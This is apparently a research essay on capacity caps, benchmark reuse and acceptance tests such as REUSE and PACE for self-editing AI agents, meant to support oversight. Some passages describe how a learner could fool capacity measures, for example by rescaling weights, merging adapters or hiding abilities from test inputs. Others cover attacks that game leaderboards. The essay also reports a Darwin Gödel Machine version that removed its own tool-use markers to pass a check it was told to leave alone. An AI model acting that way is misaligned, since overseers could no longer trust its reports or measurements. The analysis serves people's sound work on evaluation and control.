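
The measure is more useful for judging whether a model could have memorized a very large dataset. Morris and colleagues mention an 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store 3.6 gigabytes, about one two-thousandth of that text, so memorization can explain only a small part of how well it predicts the whole dataset. In their own experiments on text, models memorized individual sequences until they reached capacity and only then began to generalize. Double descent appeared where the size of the dataset in bits began to exceed the model's capacity.

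### The size of a change

An overseer could also accept the starting model as it is and cap how much the learner may change it. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a common way to make small changes. It freezes the original weights and adds an adapter, the product of two thin matrices, to each weight matrix. The adapter's rank is the width of the thin matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-1 adapter has 8,192 parameters, compared with the matrix's 16.8 million.

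John Schulman of Thinking Machines argued in *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) that low-rank adapters can match full training in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. *sft v rl* (2025) repeats the post's estimate for MATH, a set of mathematics problems. With about 10,000 problems, 32 attempts at each and a yes-or-no reward, training provides at most 320,000 bits. If the model already succeeds 90% of the time, each reward carries only 0.47 bits, for a total of about 150,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for the 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters. At 3.6 bits each, it could store about 11 million bits, over 30 times the maximum that the rewards provide.

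Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* repeats the post's warning that an adapter does worse than full training on datasets that exceed its capacity.

The size of a change, measured in bits, is an upper bound on capacity. A change of b bits can turn a fixed starting model into at most 2^b different rules, so the VC dimension of the reachable class is at most b, however large the starting model is. The sizes of successive changes add up, so the overseer can keep a running total.

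Rank also has to be measured cumulatively. Any change to a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns is the sum of at most 4,096 rank-1 changes. If the learner can merge each adapter into the model and train another, a limit on the rank of each adapter eventually places no limit on the total change. To limit that, the overseer would have to compare the current weights with the original ones.

Training very few parameters can have large effects. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 result for RoBERTa, a language model with 335 million parameters, in which training 200 parameters reached 90% of the performance of full training on one task. In *Memorization for Good* (2023), GPT-2 memorized random sequences of bytes with only 1,000 free parameters when training was restricted to a random subspace, where each free parameter can move many weights at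 once. The same number did not work efficiently in a network that had not been pretrained, so the effect of training a few parameters depends heavily on what the starting model already contains.

In 2026, researchers improved a language model's mathematical reasoning by training only about a dozen of its billions of parameters through reinforcement learning. Training on worked examples gave the best results with at least a million trainable parameters, which fits the idea that examples carry much more information than rewards.

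Twelve parameters at 16 bits each take up 192 bits, the same as 24 characters of plain text. With 10,000 yes/no test results, the description-length bound implies with 95% confidence that the true error rate is at most about 0.08 above the measured one, provided that the starting model and the method of applying the change were fixed before the data existed. If changes were capped at this size, an overseer could trust the measured error fairly well. But the cap wouldn't limit how much the model's behaviour changes, and small adapters can also make a model misaligned.

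### The local learning coefficient

Many settings of a network's weights compute nearly the same function. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory uses this redundancy to measure complexity. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) adapted the theory to individual trained networks.

Consider all the settings close to the trained weights whose loss is at most ε higher. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly like ε^λ. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. The following examples show what it counts:

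| Loss near the trained weights | Region with loss at most ε | λ |
|---|---|---|
| u² + v² | A disc with area proportional to ε | 1 |
| (u + v)² | A strip with width proportional to √ε | 1/2 |
| u⁴, with v unused | A strip with width proportional to the fourth root of ε | 1/4 |

The data determine both weights in the first row but only their sum in the second, where a change in u can cancel a change in v. A network with d weights has a coefficient of d/2 if the data determine each weight separately. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that the coefficient is lower whenever the best settings form a curve or surface instead of isolated points. The same is true of adapters, and *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) replaces their parameter count with a learning coefficient.

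Urdshals and colleagues connect the coefficient λ to description length. Suppose a sender transmits n data points by first describing a model and then encoding the data with its predictions. The sender needs to describe the weights only precisely enough that the extra loss per data point is about 1/n. The length of this description is the logarithm of the ratio between the total volume of weight settings and the volume of settings that are precise enough, which is about λ log n. They prove that a code exists whose total length exceeds the ideal length by λ log n plus smaller terms.

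For a million data points, log₂ n is about 20. A network with a million separately determined weights would therefore take about 10 million bits to describe, while one with λ = 100 would take about 2,000. An overseer can't put these figures directly into the description-length bound, because the theorem leaves a constant unspecified and assumes the model can reproduce the source of the data exactly.

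Exact coefficients are hard to find. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) notes that earlier bounds could be far from the known values even for networks this shallow. For large networks, researchers instead estimate the coefficient by sampling. Starting from the trained weights, a program repeatedly adds random noise while pulling the weights towards low loss and back towards their starting point. The estimate is

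nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss at the start),

where nβ is the strength of the pull towards low loss.

To see why this works, suppose the loss along a single direction rises by ½μu² when the weights move a distance u. If we ignore the pull back to the start, the samples have variance 1/(nβμ), so the average rise in loss is 1/(2nβ). Multiplying by nβ gives 1/2 however steep the direction is, but a flat direction, where the loss doesn't change, contributes nothing.

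### How reliable the estimates are

Urdshals and colleagues tested the estimates on Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They rounded the weights to coarser and coarser grids and recorded the smallest number of grid intervals that kept the loss from rising by more than 0.5. Over selected stretches of training, this number rose almost linearly with the estimated coefficient, with an R² of at least 0.98.

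This evidence is weaker than the close fit suggests. Both quantities usually rise during training, and the curves look similar when training time replaces the coefficient. The estimates are also implausibly low, in the hundreds even for models with billions of parameters. The leading term of the paper's formula gives the bits needed per weight as (λ/d) log₂(1/ε). For λ = 500, a billion weights and ε = 0.5, this is less than a millionth of a bit, while every grid in the experiment used more than one bit per weight. The estimates may correctly rank stages of one model's training, but an overseer couldn't use them to set an absolute cap.

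*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, November 2026) reports a more basic problem. The samples should stay in the region where the model's predictions hardly change, but none of the paper's 48 runs ended there. The runs used the standard software on the billion-parameter Pythia model and five of its parts, at four points in training, with two runs for each combination. Depending on the step size, the weights typically moved by about three or seven times their usual magnitude.

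At the smaller step size, at least 21 of the 24 estimates were negative, which is impossible for a true coefficient. The sampler had in effect trained the model further on the test batch, so the model's loss fell below its starting value. A pull strong enough to keep the samples in the region overwhelmed the effect of the loss, so the samples no longer gave useful information about the loss. Urdshals and colleagues used a different variant of the sampler and different settings, so this doesn't prove their estimates wrong. But *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) also predicts a bias that depends on the step size.

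Ji and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping their samples inside the region and using the curvature of the loss to count constrained directions. The count depends on a sensitivity setting and kept growing as they raised it. At the high end, a hundredfold increase in the setting multiplied the count by about 16. The cap would therefore need a fixed setting, and nothing in the data indicated a natural one.

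Compute is a smaller obstacle. One estimate for the 6.9-billion-parameter model took about 3.5 hours on one H200 processor. The largest model Ji and colleagues mention has 9 billion parameters, though researchers may have studied it with a related method instead of the coefficient itself. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) presents a measure of local volume that takes less compute and needs only a few samples.

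### Why a low coefficient is not a cap

The coefficient describes only the rule the network has now, and it can go from low to high with further training, so even a perfect estimate of it would not be an upper bound on capacity.

The coefficients of the parts don't determine the coefficient of the whole. Ji and colleagues give the example of two weights, a and b, both equal to 1, and an output of a + b − ab. Changing either weight alone leaves the output at 1, so each weight has a coefficient of 0. Setting both to 0 changes the output to 0, and the pair has a coefficient of 1/2. An overseer who checked each weight separately would conclude that neither mattered.

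A low coefficient doesn't limit the size of an effect either. Suppose the mean output is sθ, where θ is a weight and s is a fixed scale. The coefficient is 1/2 whether s is a thousandth or a thousand, but the same change in θ changes the mean output a million times as much in the second case.

The coefficient also depends on the inputs used to measure it. A weight that affects the output only on inputs missing from the test data contributes nothing to the coefficient. A learner could therefore keep abilities that the measurement misses, as long as they stay inactive on the test data. It might also influence the coefficient by choosing its training data. *Patterning* (2026) proposes that people choose training data to shape a model.

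### Norms and sharpness

An overseer could also cap the norm of the weights, or their sharpness, which is how quickly the loss rises when the weights change slightly. Both take fairly little compute to estimate, but a learner can change them without changing the function it computes.

Suppose a network multiplies a positive input by a weight w, applies a ReLU and multiplies the result by a weight v. Changing the weights from w = 10, v = 0.1 to w = v = 1 leaves the function unchanged but reduces the sum of the squared weights from about 100 to 2. If the loss is (vw − 1)², the change also reduces the steepest curvature from about 200 to 4. A learner could therefore meet a cap on either quantity just by rebalancing its layers. The overseer could prevent this by rebalancing the network before each measurement.

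A cap on the norm of a network's weights wouldn't limit its VC dimension. Multiplying a network's output by 0.001 leaves all its yes/no answers the same, and a ReLU network can express the same rules with arbitrarily small weights if every layer is scaled down. Norms are also hard to combine across networks, because connecting two networks in sequence multiplies their effects instead of adding them.

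Rescaling doesn't affect the true learning coefficient. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) states the general result, that smooth changes of coordinates of this kind leave it the same. In the example, it is 1/2 at both settings. The practical estimate can still change, because the pull back to the starting weights depends on their scale. If γ is the strength of that pull, Ji and colleagues' formula for a direction with curvature μ gives a contribution of

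½ · nβμ / (nβμ + γ).

With the values Urdshals and colleagues used (nβ = 30 and γ = 300), the estimate falls from about 0.48 to 0.14 when the learner rebalances its layers.

The table compares the measures on the four tests.

| Measure | Upper bound on capacity? | Computable at scale? | Valid for combined parts? | How a learner could lower the reading but keep its capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
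| W log W | Not for ReLU networks | Yes | No | Use fewer parameters in more layers |
| W L log W | Yes for ReLU networks, up to a constant | Yes | No | Move capacity into a tool |
| All bits the learner can change | Yes, if everything else is fixed | Yes | Yes | Store information outside the count |
| Bits memorized in training | No, a lower bound | Only by extrapolation | Not established | Train badly during the measurement |
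| Total bits of change from a fixed start | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the overseer adds them up | Reset the starting point or store information elsewhere |
| Adapter rank | Yes, after conversion to bits | Yes | Only with a running total | Merge each adapter and start again |
| Local learning coefficient | No, it describes the current rule | Estimates exist, with large errors | No | Rescale weights or hide abilities from the test inputs |
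| Norm or sharpness | No | Yes | No | Rescale weights |

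## What years of benchmark reuse by researchers show

For about a decade, image classification researchers did roughly what a self-modifying learner without a capacity cap would do. They kept enlarging their networks, scored each new design on the same public test images, and based the next design on whatever had scored well. This is called adaptive reuse of test data, and the history of these benchmarks gives some idea of how much harm it does in practice.

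In theory the harm can be severe. Suppose a test has 10,000 yes/no questions, and someone submits 10,000 rules that guess at random. The best of them will score about 52%. But someone who sees all the scores can reverse the answers of every rule that scored below 50% and then take a majority vote of all the rules. The majority answer will be right on about 79% of the test questions, but still only 50% of new ones. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) explains that, in general, k adaptive submissions can bias the results on n test cases by as much as √(k/n). For candidates fixed in advance, the error is only about √(ln k / n).

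### New test sets for old benchmarks

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 images from the larger collection that the original images came from. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 Flickr photographs uploaded at about the same time as the originals and paid online workers to check what each showed. They then ran a wide range of existing classifiers on the old and new images.

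| Benchmark | Classifier | Accuracy on old test | Accuracy on new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best network | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (older method) | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| ImageNet | Best network | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |
| ImageNet | Fisher vectors (older method) | 35.1% | 24.1% |

Every classifier did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But the ranking hardly changed. An extra point of accuracy on the old test went with about 1.7 extra points on the new test for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet.

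Chance could account for only about one point of the drop. The rest had to come from overfitting to the old test images or from some difference between the old and new images. The later networks tended to lose less accuracy than the earlier ones. If overfitting were the main cause, they should have lost the most, because they came from more rounds of selection on the old test. Fisher vectors, a method from before deep networks became standard, lost about as much on ImageNet as the best network did.

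Recht and colleagues also showed that a small difference in the images could easily cause such a drop. They made three versions of the new ImageNet test from the same pool of photographs, all with correct labels. The versions differed in the average share of workers who had agreed that a picture showed its category. Accuracy was 12 points lower than on the old test at 73% agreement, 3 points lower at 85%, and 2 points higher at 93%. So they attribute the drop mainly to a shift in the data.

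Researchers could not rule out that reuse had inflated every score by the same amount. A stable ranking is also of limited use to an overseer who needs to know how often a system fails. The best ImageNet network, for example, had an error rate of 17% on the old test and 28% on the new one.

### Kaggle competitions

Competitions on the website Kaggle allow a cleaner comparison because Kaggle usually splits each test set at random into a public and a private part. Entrants see their scores on the public part throughout the competition, but only the private part decides the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

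They looked most closely at the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the largest of which had 35,247 submissions. In all but one, private scores rose almost one for one with public scores. Overfitting should be worst among the entries with the highest public scores, so they also examined the top tenth. Public and private scores in this group differed by about a point in two of the four most popular of these competitions, and the public score was higher in only one of those two.

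In five competitions, the average public score was well above the private one. One had a non-random split, and another had data from only seven people. In the other three, the public or private part of the test data had between 90 and 209 cases. In all five, the gap shrank among the very best entries, whereas overfitting by selection would have widened it. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test cases as a reasonable minimum.

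A more sensitive statistical test found more large gaps than chance would produce, especially among the top entries. The test wrongly assumed that entries were independent, but some mild overfitting probably occurred.

### Why reuse did so little harm

One explanation, which Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt pointed out in 2015, is that researchers may respond mainly to clear new records. If a record has to beat the last one by at least a percentage point, there can be at most 100 records, so researchers learn little about the test data however many designs they submit.

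Another explanation is that the models were alike. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet classifiers and found that pairs of them were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images on average. If their mistakes had been independent, the figure would have been 62%. When two models make nearly the same mistakes, a test set that overstates the accuracy of one also overstates the accuracy of the other, so testing the second adds little risk of overfitting to the test set.

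With 50,000 images, the standard calculation allows someone to measure about 257,000 models to within one point, with 95% confidence. Taking the similarity between models into account raises this number about fourfold, or to 100 million under a stronger assumption about which images are easy. But these figures apply only to models chosen before any scores are seen. Someone who has seen two exact scores on 50,000 images could, in principle, choose a different third model for each of 2.5 billion possible pairs of scores. That exceeds even the 100 million limit, so this degree of similarity isn't enough to ensure the same accuracy over three rounds of unrestricted adaptive choice.

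In *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, Arora and Zhang (2021) offer an explanation that does cover adaptive choice, which is that a winning design takes few bits to describe. They imagine an expert who knew everything about the field when the test set was created, then fell asleep and has just woken up. A result's description length is the number of bits this expert would need to reproduce it. The network's weights don't count, because the expert can train a new network on the public training data. Since the expert knows nothing about the test set, the description-length bound applies however many designs researchers tried.

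### Counting the bits in a design

The simplest architecture choice is to pick one of ten standard types of layer, which takes 4 bits. A new type of layer takes more. Batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network, became known only after the ImageNet test set existed, so the description has to spell out its formula. Arora and Zhang draw the formula as a diagram with 12 nodes and 12 arrows:

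- Each arrow takes 5 bits, for a total of 60.
- The one numerical constant takes 8 bits.
- The five arithmetic operations take 5 bits each, for a total of 25.

This makes 93 bits, rounded to 100. By a similar count, the sequence of layers in ResNet-152, a 152-layer network, takes 86 bits. The full recipe, including how to prepare the images and train the network, takes between 426 and 1,032 bits. The total depends on how the English text is encoded and on whether the expert already knows the recipe for AlexNet, an earlier network.

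With 50,000 test images and 95% confidence, the simple form of the bound gives the following limits on how far the true error can exceed the measured error.

| Description | Bits | Slack |
|---|---|---|
| One choice among up to 16 options | 4 | 0.8 points |
| Batch normalization | 100 | 2.7 points |
| ResNet-152, shortest count | 426 | 5.5 points |
| ResNet-152, longest count | 1,032 | 8.5 points |
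| A recipe ten times as long | 10,000 | 26 points |

Arora and Zhang use a sharper version of the bound, which accounts for low error rates varying less by chance. ResNet-152 had a measured error of 4.5%, counting an error when the right category was not among the network's five best guesses. Their bound puts the true error at no more than 7.4% with the shortest count and 9.5% with the longest.

The bound also explains why the random guessers could do so much damage. Describing their vote requires recording, for each of the 10,000 rules, whether to reverse its answers. That takes 10,000 bits, far too many for a test with 10,000 questions.

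Network size hardly matters in this calculation. The description of ResNet-152 repeats one block of layers 36 times. Changing that number to 72 would greatly enlarge the network and the class of rules it can express, but would add only about one bit to the description. So researchers could enlarge their networks without limit and still have fairly reliable test results, as long as the recipes stayed short. For a self-modifying learner, this suggests limiting the number of bits it chooses after seeing test results, rather than the size of its hypothesis class.

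However, the bound leaves much of the record unexplained. It allows several points of overfitting, while the effects on Kaggle were mostly below one point. It also doesn't explain why rankings held up, because the measured errors of ResNet-152 and DenseNet-264 differ by only 0.8 points, which is less than the overfitting the bound allows for either. The counts also involve some judgement. For example, the shortest count is valid only if the designers of AlexNet hadn't used the 2012 ImageNet test data. Arora and Zhang think they probably hadn't, because the deadline for the AlexNet paper came before that year's contest began.

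### What the record cannot show

Human researchers tested designs slowly. The busiest of the 34 Kaggle competitions scored by accuracy had only about 35,000 submissions, from many teams, and people often had reasons for choosing a design besides its last score. An automated agent can try designs much faster, and its edits can be much longer than a change in the number of layers.

Published designs are also a selected sample. Arora and Zhang note that teams search through huge numbers of models and publish only the best, which should make published scores too high. But a design that worked only on the benchmark may have been less likely to catch on and be included in a later replication. These two kinds of selection have opposite effects, which the replications can't separate.

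The studies also covered only classification, mostly with a single score for each model and a training set kept separate from the test. Language models often have several scores and training data that isn't kept separate from the test. *Position* (2025), a paper on how to test AI systems, adds that rankings are stable only when all the models train on the same data, which competing language models rarely do.

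### Leaked test items in language models

A language model's training text may include the test. This differs from overfitting by selection, in which developers use test scores to choose between models but never train on the test items. Such a leak also invalidates the description-length bound, because the expert could reproduce the result only by training on the test answers.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for leaks in four models trained only to predict text. Each model answered a test question and then kept writing. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced other questions from the same test, along with their answers, although none of these were in its input. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, compared with 9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base. Averaged over 20 benchmarks, ERNIE had the highest score of the four, at 85%. When leaked items earned no credit, its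 score fell to 69%, the lowest. The leak is not in doubt, but this correction is harsh because the model could probably have solved some of the leaked problems anyway.

Leaks also affect the leading commercial models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 500 software-repair tasks. All the models it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, where leaks were rarer. OpenAI later reported that the pass rate of leading models on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, though the scores alone can't show how much of this was real progress.

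Leaks do not always change rankings. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared 47 public models on original test questions and on paraphrases. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. But when they added models that other researchers had deliberately trained on one benchmark's test set, two of these fell by 10 and 17 places on the paraphrases. Rankings change little if all the models have seen about the same amount of the test. That seems to have been true of the 47 public models, which date from the time of Llama 2 and Llama 3, but it was not true of the four newer models above.

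A score below 100% doesn't rule out that the test set leaked into the training data. *Gaperon* (2025) trained a family of English and French models, deliberately adding test sets late in training, and the models still made mistakes on them.

### Overfitting by selection in language models

Selection can inflate scores even if no test item leaks. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes on their answers. Some companies could test several versions privately and publish only the best score, and Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores varied independently, the best score would on average be about two standard errors too high. With enough votes for each version, the error would be small, but it could still change the order of closely matched models.

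*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) points out that when a benchmark has several criteria, many more submissions can be the best on at least one of them, which weakens the protection that Blum and Hardt described. If the number of criteria is fixed, the test set has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. But if the number of criteria also grows with that logarithm, the test set has to grow with the square root of the number of submissions in the worst case.

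They demonstrated the problem on four language-model benchmarks with an attack much like the vote of random guessers. They took two existing models and built as many as 32,768 "routers", each of which sent every question to one of the two at random. The leaderboard revealed a router's scores only if no earlier entry was at least as good on every criterion and better on one. A final router then followed the majority of the routers that had looked good. It ranked first on the reused questions in 95% of trials, averaged over the benchmarks, and in 49% when the leaderboard revealed only new records in a single overall score. It never ranked first on held-out questions.

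All the other routers were fixed in advance, so the attack needed only one adaptive step. It was deliberate, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development does anything similar. But its success fits Arora and Zhang's explanation, since recording which of the 32,768 routers vote takes up to 32,768 bits, at least 30 times as many as the recipe for ResNet-152 takes.

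## Experiments with agents that edit themselves

Self-editing agents run the same cycle of redesign and scoring as benchmark researchers, except that a program chooses the next design. Most experiments on controlling this cycle have changed the rule for accepting edits, not the learner's capacity.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues presented a working system of this kind in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025). It starts with a simple coding agent, a program that lets a language model read files, edit them and run commands. Each round has three steps:

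1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring those that score well and have few offspring.
2. The parent receives a suggestion drawn from the record of a failed task and rewrites its own code accordingly.
3. The system tests the new version on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

The archive also keeps versions that score worse than their parents, because one of them may lead to a better version later. After 80 rounds, the best score had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of software-repair tasks, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages.

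The language model's weights never change, but nothing limits the length of the code around it or the tools that the code can define. The reachable class therefore has no capacity cap.

In one run, the researchers asked the system to fix the agent, which sometimes claimed to have run tests when it had not. They scored each version by checking for special markers that the agent's code wrote to a log whenever it actually used a tool. One version got a perfect score by removing the code that wrote the markers, although it had been instructed to leave the markers alone.

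A cap on program length would not have blocked this edit, because deleting code makes a program shorter. A statistical test of the score would not have blocked it either, since such tests detect scores that are high by luck. This version would have scored just as well on fresh cases because the fault was in what the check measured.

### A small test of a cap

One experiment, a polynomial simulation in the first version of the paper by Wang and colleagues, compares a capped learner with an uncapped one. The capped learner made about 59 fewer errors on 1,000 test points.

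But only the capped learner also had to pass a validation check. Isolating the effect of the cap would require a learner with the validation check but without the cap. Wang and colleagues list four acceptance rules in their set-up, and one appears from its label to be this combination. They give a final loss for only one uncapped learner, however, and describe its rule as the one based on training loss. The revised version of the paper contains no experiments.

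### Limiting what the learner finds out

An overseer can also limit how much the learner finds out about the test data, instead of limiting the learner's capacity. REUSE, a method from *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), does this while letting the learner test against the same fixed evaluation set throughout a run. With probability at least 1 − α, all the accepted edits are real improvements.

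A useless edit can pass an ordinary test because the learner picks the luckiest of several candidates in a round, or because it runs so many rounds that a lucky candidate eventually turns up. Standard statistical corrections deal with both problems by adjusting for the number of tests, but they don't deal with adaptive reuse of the evaluation set, which can also let a useless edit pass.

REUSE handles adaptive reuse by restricting the feedback that the proposer, the part of the learner that suggests edits, gets. The proposer may see everything about a separate development set, but it learns nothing about the evaluation set except which candidate, if any, the test accepted in each round.

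Suppose the proposer makes one suggestion per round. By the third round there are four possible histories: two rejections, two acceptances, or one of each in either order. The proposer's code, random numbers and development data determine what it would suggest after each history, so it has only four possible suggestions for round three. The evaluation set affects only which of the four it makes. The overseer can therefore treat all four as candidates fixed in advance and add up their chances of passing by luck.

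With K candidates per round, the number of possible histories before round t that contain p acceptances is

C(t − 1, p) · K^p,

where C(t − 1, p) counts the ways to choose the p rounds with an acceptance, and K^p counts the ways to choose the winner in each. REUSE divides the total error budget α among all these possibilities. Each comparison in round t gets

δ = α / [t(t + 1) · (p + 1)(p + 2) · C(t − 1, p) · K^(p+1)].

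The extra factor of K covers the candidates in the current round. The first two factors in the denominator make the shares add up to at most α, even over an unlimited run.

At round 100 of a run with eight candidates per round and five acceptances so far, there are about 71.5 million ways to place the acceptances among the earlier rounds and 32,768 ways to choose the winners. Together these give 2.3 trillion possible histories, so recording which one occurred takes about 41 bits. With α = 0.05, the share δ for one comparison is about 6 × 10⁻²¹.

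To pass, a candidate has to beat the current version by a margin that luck would produce with a probability of no more than about δ. The test looks only at examples that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. If the candidate is no better, it wins each of these with a probability of at most one half. By default, half of δ goes to this test and the other half to a lower bound on the size of the gain. The smallest gain that the test can reliably detect is then roughly

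√(2d · ln(2/δ) / n),

where n is the number of evaluation examples and d is the share on which the two versions differ.

With n = 10,000 and d = 10%, the versions differ on 1,000 examples. In round 100 after five acceptances, the candidate has to win about 654 of them and lose 346, a gain of 3.1 percentage points. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of acceptances.

| Acceptances before round 100 | Length of the history | Smallest detectable gain, 10,000 examples | Smallest detectable gain, 2,000 examples |
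|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 bits | 1.8 points | 4.0 points |
| 5 | 41 bits | 3.1 points | 6.9 points |
| 10 | 74 bits | 3.8 points | 8.4 points |

An acceptance adds many more bits to the history than a rejection does. Going from round 100 to round 200 with no further acceptances adds only about 5 bits.

Exact scores would reveal far more. A score on 10,000 examples can take 10,001 values, so eight scores in each of 99 rounds could carry about 10,500 bits. The vote of random guessers needed about that many bits to beat a test with 10,000 questions.

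REUSE's guarantee holds for any proposer, including one that can write any program, because the formula doesn't depend on the proposer's capacity. With a cap of K = 100 and 10,000 validation cases, the two-gate rule accepts only gains above 20 points, but it lets the learner see everything about the validation data. REUSE gives up that feedback and can detect much smaller gains without limiting what the learner can express.

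### Cheating with accept and reject alone

Even these few bits can make a test unreliable if its standard rises too slowly. Sun and colleagues prove this with a proposer that adds arbitrary quirks to a system that don't affect its true performance. It pairs each quirk with a very small real improvement, sized so that the edit passes only if the quirk happens to help on the evaluation set. Each acceptance therefore identifies a quirk that helped by chance.

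After enough acceptances, the proposer combines the quirks that raised the measured score by chance into one last edit, which makes no real improvement. Each quirk adds a little to the score, and together they add enough for the edit to pass. This works like the earlier vote of random guessers, except that the proposer never sees a score.

ln(1/δ) has to grow roughly like p · ln(Kt/p) as the number of acceptances p increases to prevent the attack. The standard in REUSE grows at about this rate. The proof covers a family of threshold tests on graded scores, so it doesn't establish that every test on right-or-wrong answers has to become equally strict.

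### Two hundred rounds of self-editing

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a program that uses terrain and soil data to predict whether a patch of forest has a particular type of tree cover. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, proposed up to eight changes to the program in each of 200 rounds. Each change could alter at most two settings, such as the type of model or the number of training steps. The researchers ran every method 30 times with an evaluation set of 2,000 examples and 30 times with 10,000. They counted an acceptance as false if the change brought no gain on 50,000 examples that no method saw.

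| Acceptance rule | False acceptances, 2,000 examples | Final gain | False acceptances, 10,000 examples | Final gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of eight | 75 of 390 | 7.04 points | 71 of 426 | 7.19 points |
| Elite | 89 of 429 | 6.72 points | 59 of 410 | 6.85 points |
| Darwin Gödel Machine style | 34 of 193 | 3.89 points | 18 of 217 | 4.03 points |
| 5% test for each candidate | 4 of 193 | 6.45 points | 3 of 243 | 7.23 points |
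| 5% divided among 1,600 tests | 0 of 38 | 2.35 points | 0 of 194 | 6.90 points |
| REUSE | 0 of 97 | 7.02 points | 0 of 177 | 7.19 points |

The first three rules accept whichever candidate has the largest measured gain, however small. "Best of eight" always edits the current version, while "Elite" edits one of the four best versions so far. Elite had the highest false acceptance rate, at 20.7%, and REUSE had no false acceptances.

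The false acceptances did little damage. "Best of eight" made 75 of them with the smaller evaluation set and still finished level with REUSE. Its final score on the evaluation set overstated its true gain by only 0.43 points with the smaller set and 0.15 points with 10,000 examples. Human researchers' reuse of benchmarks has also done much less harm than the worst case allows. Sun and colleagues cite work by Bertran, Roth and Wu on machine-learning research agents as similar evidence.

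The comparison also doesn't show that hiding the scores prevented false acceptances. The rule that divided its 5% among 1,600 tests showed the proposer every score and made no false acceptances either. But it rejected too many good changes when it had only 2,000 examples.

REUSE found more of the good changes partly because it rarely used the evaluation set. It first screened candidates on the 20,000 development examples, then tested only the most promising ones on the evaluation set. In a follow-up with ten new runs, it used the evaluation set about four times per run. If each test involves a single candidate, the formula gives a smallest detectable gain of 3.1 points with 2,000 examples on the fourth test, after three acceptances. This is the same as with 10,000 examples in round 100. A variant that used the evaluation set in every round made no false acceptances but accepted only about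 one change per run.

The screening seems to have changed the search as well as the test, so the final gains reflect both changes. Four of the 30 REUSE runs with the smaller evaluation set gained more than 9 points, while no run of any other method gained more than 7.44.

Another experiment better isolated the effect of the final test. Sun and colleagues weakened the screening so that bad candidates would get through, then ran the system ten times with the final test and ten times without it. With the test, the system rejected all nine bad candidates and made 47 good changes. Without it, the system accepted six bad changes, the worst of which lowered performance by 0.56 points. Both versions ended with about the same performance.

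Thirty runs without a false acceptance are too few to confirm an error rate of 5% per run, since the result is compatible with a true rate of up to 9.5%. The guarantee comes from the proof, which is also the only support for using REUSE with very expressive learners. These runs did not test such learners, because the proposer chose from a short menu of settings and could not write its own code.

REUSE also records how much improvement it can certify, which could be useful to an overseer. In runs with 2,000 examples, it certified an average gain of 3.1 points when the true gain was 7.0. With 10,000 examples, it certified 5.3 of 7.2 points. These certified gains come from comparing the final version directly with the first. Adding up the certified gains of each accepted change gives much lower totals, 0.9 and 2.7 points, because a separate margin of error is subtracted at every step.

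### Other acceptance tests

*PACE* uses a test that works like a series of bets on the candidate. The stake starts at 1. On each problem where the candidate and the current version get different results, the stake grows by half if the candidate wins and shrinks by half if it loses. If the candidate is no better, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so the system adopts a candidate whose stake gets that far. The test can stop as soon as this happens, which saves evaluations.

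Eight wins in a row are enough, since 1.5⁸ is about 26, and every loss requires more wins. A candidate therefore has to solve at least eight more problems than the current version, which is a gain of 20 percentage points on the experiments' development set of only 40 problems.

The experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, which solved school mathematics problems while another model edited their instructions. In one set-up, the starting instructions contained a harmful sentence, and removing it brought a large gain. The *PACE* rule made only this change. A greedy rule, which adopts any candidate with a higher score, made about three changes per run, 30% to 42% of them false.

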